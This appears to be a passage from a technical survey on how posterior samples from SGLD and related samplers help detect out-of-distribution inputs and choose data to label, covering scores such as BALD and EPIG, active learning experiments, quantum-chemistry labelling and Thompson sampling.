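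The choice of images for the extra class can greatly affect which unfamiliar images a network rejects. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Outlier exposure, which trains a network to be unsure about unusual images, can also make it unsure about images it would otherwise classify correctly. In the same paper, it reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on altered images by more than 10%.

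### Scores from the raw outputs

Changing the score used to detect unfamiliar inputs is easier than changing how the network is trained. The softmax discards the overall level of the network's raw outputs, or logits. For example, logits of 10 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 2 and −8, although the lower values may be typical of unfamiliar inputs. Scores based on the logits keep that level.

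*Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) averages the logits over the sampled networks and uses the largest average as the score. A low score indicates an out-of-distribution input. Disagreement between the networks lowers the score. If two networks give logits of (10, 0) and (0, 10), the score is 5, but if both give (10, 0), it is 10. Averaging logits hides disagreement when the goal is a predicted probability, but here it helps reveal disagreement. The paper's other new score, kNN+, compares the averaged logits with those of nearby training examples, both overall and within each class.

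Each experiment used 500 networks sampled with the variational method Bayes by Backprop rather than SGLD, so the results are only indirect evidence about SGLD samples. The table shows AUROCs, averaged over four out-of-distribution datasets, for networks trained on 5,000 images.

| Score | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Single network, entropy | 0.794 | 0.905 |
| Single network, largest logit | 0.761 | 0.907 |
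| Sampled networks, mutual information | 0.953 | 0.687 |
| Sampled networks, predictive entropy | 0.956 | 0.912 |
| Sampled networks, largest average logit | 0.964 | 0.926 |
| Sampled networks, kNN+ | 0.964 | 0.909 |

On MNIST, the sampled networks were far better at detection than the single network, though their classification accuracy was only about one percentage point higher. With 500 or 1,000 training images, the single network was also a much worse classifier, so a poor fit probably explains part of its disadvantage there. On CIFAR-10, where both kinds of network started from ImageNet-trained weights, using the entropy of 500 averaged networks instead of one raised the AUROC only from 0.905 to 0.912. The study did not include a deep ensemble, so the MNIST gain might come from averaging any set of networks.

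In theory, mutual information should have been the best score, because merely ambiguous images don't raise it. Raina and Schmah attribute its low AUROC on CIFAR-10 to the simple Gaussian prior, noting that it did well on MNIST, where they used a mixture of two Gaussians. *Logit Disagreement* (Raina, 2025) casts doubt on this explanation, because mutual information still averaged an AUROC of 0.961 on MNIST with a simple Gaussian prior.

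The width of the approximate posterior is another possible cause. In the CIFAR-10 experiments in *Logit Disagreement*, Raina multiplied the standard deviations in the linear layer by 100 to make the sampled networks vary more. Mutual information then averaged 0.930, close to the 0.941 of predictive entropy. The network was also larger and more accurate, so the change can't be attributed to width alone. But if sampled networks hardly differ, mutual information has little disagreement to measure, whereas predictive entropy still includes the uncertainty in each network's own predictions. An SGLD chain that stays close to its starting point or runs at a low temperature could have the same problem.

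Raina also applied the score D from the autoencoder study to classifiers, replacing each likelihood with the logit of the predicted class and setting negative logits to a tiny positive number. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, D had a miss rate of 16.1% on house numbers, compared with 21.6% for predictive entropy and 33.6% for mutual information. On MNIST against Fashion-MNIST, predictive entropy did better than D, with a miss rate of 6.0% compared with 8.7%. These networks again came from variational inference, but computing D requires only a set of saved networks, so SGLD users could do it without retraining.

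### Uncertain labels and unfamiliar inputs

Li and colleagues argue that changing the score cannot solve the underlying problem. A classifier's uncertainty is about which known label to choose, whereas detection requires knowing whether the input came from a different distribution. A classifier for cats and dogs might confidently label an airplane a cat if the airplane has the features that the network uses to tell cats from dogs.

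In their experiments, networks were uncertain about some ordinary ImageNet photographs because the photographs contained several objects. When the researchers compared these photographs with OOD images, AUROCs based on the networks' outputs were only around 0.6. Networks were also confident about many unfamiliar images. Across 14 models trained on ImageNet, the average miss rate was over 60%, and striped textures were almost impossible to tell from ordinary images.

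Mutual information avoids the first kind of error if the sampled networks agree that several labels fit. It does not help when all the networks are confidently wrong. Li and colleagues add that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate, even though unfamiliar inputs stay just as unfamiliar. They tested this with a Laplace approximation for the last layer of a network that classified airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, the method got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and its performance approached that of a single network.

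The last-layer experiment is a favourable case for their argument because the features going into the layer were fixed, so more data could determine nearly all of the remaining weights. In a full network, some weights keep their prior distribution however many examples there are, as the dead pixels show. More data of the same kind would not remove disagreement that comes from those weights.

Sampling only the last layer also cannot correct for fixed features that fail to distinguish new inputs from the training data. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped so much that a detector based on distances between features had an AUROC of only 0.537. Networks that share those features and differ only in the last layer would make similar predictions for dogs and cats, however accurately the user sampled their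 weights. Sampling the earlier layers could produce networks with different features, but fitting the training data doesn't require features that separate dogs from cats.

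## Do the samples help choose which data to label?

Disagreement among sampled networks can also help decide which inputs to label. Labels are often the most expensive part of a dataset, for instance when a doctor has to examine every scan. Active learning tries to spend the labelling budget on the inputs whose labels would improve the model most, and these are not always the most unfamiliar ones. A blurred photograph of an unknown object may be easy to flag as unfamiliar, but labelling it would hardly help a network that sorts clothing.

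There is little direct evidence on using SGLD to choose which data to label, and most of it comes from small image datasets. Selection based on SGLD and related samplers has usually worked better than random selection, but not clearly better than simpler methods.

### The active learning loop

The usual version starts with a few labelled examples and a large pool of unlabelled inputs, then repeats four steps:

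1. Train on the labelled examples. With SGLD, this means running the chain and saving samples.
2. Use the saved networks to score every input in the pool.
3. Buy labels for the inputs with the highest scores.
4. Add them to the training set and start again, until the budget runs out.

The formula that produces the scores is called the acquisition function. The natural baseline is the same model trained on the same number of randomly chosen labels. Scoring can take a lot of computation, because running 100 saved networks on a pool of 50,000 images takes 5 million forward passes per round.

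### Three ways to score the pool

The simplest rule, maximum entropy, requests the label of the input with the highest predictive entropy. Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD) instead uses the mutual information score, which is how much the label should reduce the entropy of the posterior over weights. Computing that reduction directly would require a new chain for every possible label of every input in the pool. But mutual information is symmetric, so the saved networks' predictions give the same number without retraining.

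Bickford Smith, Foster and Rainforth (2024), in *Making Better Use of Unlabelled Data in Bayesian Active Learning*, recommend a third score, the expected predictive information gain (EPIG). It measures how much a label should reduce uncertainty about the predictions the user cares about:

EPIG(x) = average over x\* and y of [ H(y\* | x\*) − H(y\* | x\*, x, y) ].

Here x is the candidate input, y its unknown label, and x\* a target input of the kind the model will face in use. The saved networks supply the joint probability of the two labels:

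p(y, y\* | x, x\*) ≈ (1/S) Σ p(y | x, θₛ) p(y\* | x\*, θₛ).

Suppose a classifier has to tell handwritten 1s from 7s on order forms. The table shows the probability that each of four saved networks assigns to a 1. Image A is a smudged stroke, image B has an ornate style that never appears on the forms, and image C has an ordinary style that the networks have not yet learned to classify. The last row is a typical digit from a form, which serves as the target for EPIG.

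| Image | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 | Entropy | BALD | EPIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.688 | 0.378 | 0 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.673 | 0.205 | 0.126 |
| Target | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | – | – | – |

Entropy selects A, although A's label would not help to tell which network is right. BALD selects B, because B's label would favour either networks 1 and 2 or networks 3 and 4. But each pair is evenly split over the target, so the average prediction there would stay at 50% either way.

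EPIG selects C. If C is a 1, Bayes' rule gives networks 1 and 3 three times the weight of networks 2 and 4, because they gave that label a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.3. The probability that the target is a 1 then rises from 50% to 70%. If C is a 7, that probability falls to 20%.

Bickford Smith and colleagues prove that an input's EPIG never exceeds its BALD score. A label can improve predictions only by providing information about the weights, and some of that information may be irrelevant to the targets.

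### Tests with SGLD on images

In *Adversarial Distillation of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, Wang, Vicol and colleagues (2018) used SGLD samples to choose which MNIST images to label. They started with 20 labelled images, two of each digit, and in each round labelled the ten images with the highest predictive entropy. The network learned faster this way than with randomly chosen images, and at least as well as when dropout was used to estimate the entropy. The paper shows these results only as curves and doesn't give the number of labels saved.

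In a Cambridge dissertation, *Investigating Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks via Active Learning*, Barbano (2019) compared more methods. The networks had two hidden layers of 400 units. On MNIST, they started with 200 labels and added 500 more, 50 at a time. On Fashion-MNIST, they started with 500 and added 2,500 more, 250 at a time. Barbano used BALD to choose data for each Bayesian method and entropy to choose data for an ordinary network. The table shows the difference between each method and the ordinary network in log-likelihood and in accuracy (percentage points), averaged over the whole run. Positive numbers favour the Bayesian method.

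| Method | MNIST log-likelihood | MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST log-likelihood | Fashion-MNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGLD | 0.010 | 0.2 | 0.021 | 0.0 |
| Preconditioned SGLD | −0.015 | 0.0 | 0.027 | 1.7 |
| Dropout | −0.013 | 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.7 |
| Variational, independent weights | −0.020 | 0.0 | 0.053 | 0.7 |
| Variational, correlated weights | 0.062 | 2.5 | 0.048 | 3.2 |

On MNIST, SGLD's advantage in log-likelihood was smaller than its standard deviation of 0.016, so neither version of SGLD clearly beat the ordinary network. On Fashion-MNIST, both versions had a slightly better log-likelihood, but only the preconditioned version was more accurate. The variational method that models correlations between weights did best overall. With a third hidden layer, SGLD kept its gain of 0.021 on Fashion-MNIST, while the gains from dropout and the simpler variational method almost disappeared.

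These gaps combine the effect of choosing different images with the effect of averaging networks. An average of 100 sampled networks can have a better log-likelihood than one network trained on the same labels, so part of the gain may come from averaging alone. Separating the effects would require training each kind of model on the images the other selected.

Barbano suspects that slow mixing hurt SGLD's results, and the settings support this. With 200 labels and minibatches of about half the dataset, 400 passes take only about 800 steps. Barbano also scaled the injected noise by the size of the dataset, as Li and colleagues had suggested. Li and colleagues' chains were colder than intended, and if Barbano's were too, their samples' predictions would have differed too little for BALD to work well.

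On Fashion-MNIST, the BALD score did much better than maximum entropy, which often did worse than random choice. One likely reason is that the dataset contains many ambiguous garments, such as shirts that look like pullovers. The entropy score keeps selecting these images for labeling, even when more labels can't resolve the ambiguity.

### Buying measurements

Two studies with other samplers give better evidence that choosing data with posterior samples can beat choosing at random. In one, *Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Hernández-Lobato and Adams (2015) used HMC to draw 500 posterior samples for a network with ten hidden units. Choosing data with these samples gave significantly lower errors than random choice on four regression datasets. HMC can sample such a small network far more thoroughly than SGLD can sample a large one, so this result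 shows what good samples can achieve.

*Icebreaker* (Gong, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2019) uses SGHMC to decide which individual measurements to buy. In a hospital, for example, each test on each patient has a price, and buying every test for a new patient may be wasteful. The model, a variational autoencoder with sampled decoder weights, can fill in missing values. When that is the goal, the acquisition score is the mutual information between the missing value and the decoder weights. When the goal is to predict an outcome, the score has an added term for the information that the target variable would provide about the weights once the measurement is known.

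Tests of the method covered standard tabular datasets, film ratings, and the prediction of deaths in intensive care from 17 medical measurements. The method beat random selection with the same model, most clearly when there were few data. Both versions used the same sampler, so the comparison isolates the effect of how the data were chosen.

Icebreaker also beat a method that acquired complete rows. On a dataset of Boston house prices, with about 500 values to acquire, that method filled 50 complete rows, while Icebreaker spread its selections over 260 partial ones. In the intensive care data, Icebreaker's early selections were concentrated on three measurements from the Glasgow coma scale, which doctors already considered important.

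### Buying quantum calculations during a simulation

Chemists use neural networks to predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them, then simulate how the atoms move. Each training label requires a density functional theory (DFT) calculation, a computationally demanding approximation to quantum mechanics. In *On-the-Fly Fine-Tuning of Foundational Neural Network Potentials*, Rensmeyer, Kramer and Niggemann (2025) use SGHMC samples to decide when to run a DFT calculation.

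The method starts with a pretrained network and places a Gaussian prior around its weights. Eight chains provide eight networks, whose average drives the simulation. At each step, the method uses the disagreement among the networks to estimate the probability that the energy error exceeds a limit set by the user. If this probability is above 5%, it runs a DFT calculation and adds the result to the training data.

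The raw disagreement between the networks underestimated the error, which in one simulation was typically about twice as large. The method therefore estimates a correction factor from the errors found when it obtained earlier labels. It starts with a prior that assumes large errors, because an overconfident model would stop requesting labels and might never get the data needed to correct it.

In a simulation of an ethanol molecule with 20,000 time steps, the method used 65 calculations, only two of them in the second half. On 150 randomly chosen structures, the typical energy error was 0.14 kcal/mol, compared with 0.96 for the pretrained network. In a simulation of protons moving through a crystal, lowering the error limit from 15 to 5 kcal/mol increased the number of calculations from 31 to 285.

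Rensmeyer and colleagues compared the tuned networks with the original one, not with networks tuned on randomly chosen structures, so the lower errors combine the benefit of more data with that of choosing it well. The timing of the requested calculations is better evidence that the method chooses well. One kind of transition between ethanol's stable shapes accounted for about 5% of the first three picoseconds, but 16% of the calculations requested in that period. In the crystal simulation with the stricter limit, the method requested 56% more calculations around proton jumps than at other times.

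### Why BALD can do worse than random choice

Bickford Smith and colleagues found that BALD sometimes did worse than random choice, while EPIG reliably improved on it. Image B in the example shows how BALD can do worse. BALD gives high scores to inputs that are informative about any weights, including weights that matter only for inputs the model will never see. A pool collected automatically from the web may contain many such inputs, and BALD can use much of the labelling budget on them. Random choice selects inputs in proportion to how common they are in the pool. This weakness of BALD comes from the score, so accurate posterior samples would not remove it.

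Bickford Smith and colleagues note that many studies use curated pools in which nearly every input is relevant, which makes random choice look better than it would in practice.

### Very few labels

BALD also depends on separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, which is hardest at the start of the loop. Bickford Smith and colleagues trained networks on 10 MNIST digits and then on 10,000. With deep ensembles, dropout and variational inference, much of the uncertainty estimated to be irreducible after 10 labels had disappeared after 10,000. The underfitting described earlier explains this, because BALD wrongly counts the networks' vague predictions as ambiguity in the images. The experiment did not include SGLD, but SGLD samples can give equally vague predictions when labels are scarce.

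Sampling the broad posterior at T = 1 can also require much more training data. Thaler, Doehner and Zavadlav (2022), in *Scalable Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Neural Network Potentials*, ran preconditioned SGLD on simulations of liquid water, where each training example was a box of 1,000 molecules. At T = 0.01, 30 boxes were enough to produce accurate models, but at T = 1 the chain needed 1,000. With 300 boxes at T = 1, the models were very inaccurate, and with 100 or fewer the simulations became unstable.

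Thaler and colleagues did not run an active learning loop, but their results suggest that cooling makes the early models usable while also reducing the disagreement that BALD measures. They found that a single chain was overconfident and that eight or ten chains were much better. Deep ensembles gave comparable uncertainty estimates with less training, so they are an obvious baseline for any acquisition experiment with SGLD.

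One way to avoid the worst of the early rounds is to start by labelling more randomly chosen examples. Barbano suggests doing this until the network is at least 60% accurate. Another way is to train an encoder on the unlabelled pool first. Bickford Smith and colleagues do this, then freeze the encoder and apply Bayesian inference only to a small prediction head. Using SGLD to sample only the head would make each round faster, but all the sampled networks would share any weakness in the frozen features.

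### Restarting or continuing the chain

After each round of labeling, the user can start a new chain or continue the old one. Continuing makes sense in principle because the new posterior is proportional to the old one multiplied by the likelihood of the new labels, so the old samples should already be close to the right region. However, a chain that mixes slowly may stay in a mode that suited the old data but fits the new labels poorly.

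Barbano retrained from scratch in every round, and Gong and colleagues reinitialised their model each time to avoid local optima. Rensmeyer and colleagues instead continued their eight chains for 2,000 steps after each new label. They sampled the new example more often, so that it appeared about once in every minibatch of five, and reduced its weight in the gradient to keep the estimate correct on average. In their experiments on fixed datasets, the chains ran for at least 100,000 steps before the first sample. Restarting the chains and running them that long after each new label would have taken at least 50 times as many steps.

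Their simulations add one example at a time to a network that already works, which favours continuing the existing chains. An image classifier that starts with 20 labels may change much more between rounds. A reasonable compromise is to continue the chains in most rounds, occasionally start a few new ones, and check whether the old and new chains rank the pool similarly.

Users who adapt ordinary training code must also update N, the number of labels, as they add data, because N sets the strength of the injected noise. If the dataset grows from 200 to 700 labels but the code still uses N = 200, the noise variance is 3.5 times too large and the chain samples at temperature T = 3.5.

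### Near-duplicates in a batch

Running a new chain after every label would usually take too long, so users label data in batches. Barbano chose the images with the highest individual scores and noted that this can select groups of similar images. If image B is in the pool twice, both copies have the top BALD score, although labeling the second would add much less information than labeling the first.

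Kirsch and colleagues proposed BatchBALD in 2019 to fix this by scoring a whole batch jointly (*PowerEvaluationBALD*, 2021). In the example, the individual scores of two copies of B add up to 0.755, but their joint mutual information with the weights is only 0.530. B and C have a joint score of 0.583, so the more varied pair ranks higher. Computing the exact joint score is impractical for large batches, because 50 images with ten classes have 10⁵⁰ possible combinations of labels.

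A simpler approach is to add randomness. The method in *PowerEvaluationBALD* and the one by Gong and colleagues both draw each batch at random, with probabilities based on the individual scores, instead of always taking the highest-scoring inputs. This makes a batch less likely to include a whole cluster of similar inputs, but does not rule it out. Smaller batches also help. Rensmeyer and colleagues update their networks after every new label, which matters in a simulation because successive structures are almost identical, so one label can make the networks confident about the next few hundred steps.

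### Thompson sampling

In a contextual bandit problem, a system has to make good decisions while it is still learning. It receives information about a situation, chooses an action and observes the reward for that action only. For example, a news site can record whether a reader clicks on the article it showed, but not whether the reader would have clicked on another.

Thompson sampling draws one set of weights from the posterior and chooses the action that network rates highest. Suppose all four sampled networks give article A a 50% chance of a click. For article B, three give 30% and one gives 80%. B's average is 42.5%, so a system that always follows the average would show A and collect no more data on B. Thompson sampling shows B a quarter of the time. If B is better, the clicks will shift the posterior towards the network that favoured it.

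SGLD seems well suited to this because each decision needs only one network, which can use the chain's current weights. The chain can keep running as new rewards arrive. But neighbouring states of a chain are similar, so a slow chain may lead to the same choice many times in a row. If it never reaches weights that favour B, the system will never show B and never collect the data that would correct it. Cooling the chain has a similar effect because it makes rare but plausible predictions even rarer.

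*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes using an ensemble of neural networks in place of posterior samples. Each network learns from the same observations with different random noise added, and takes a few gradient steps after each new observation. The differences between the networks represent posterior uncertainty.

In 2018, Riquelme and colleagues compared approximate Bayesian methods on a series of contextual bandit problems. According to Barbano's summary, many methods that do well in ordinary supervised learning explored poorly and made worse decisions. SGLD's accuracy on a fixed test set is therefore weak evidence for using it in a bandit, although this general result does not establish how well Langevin methods explore. When using SGLD in a bandit, it is safer to run several chains from different starting points and pick one at random for each decision, so that one stuck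 chain does not determine every choice.
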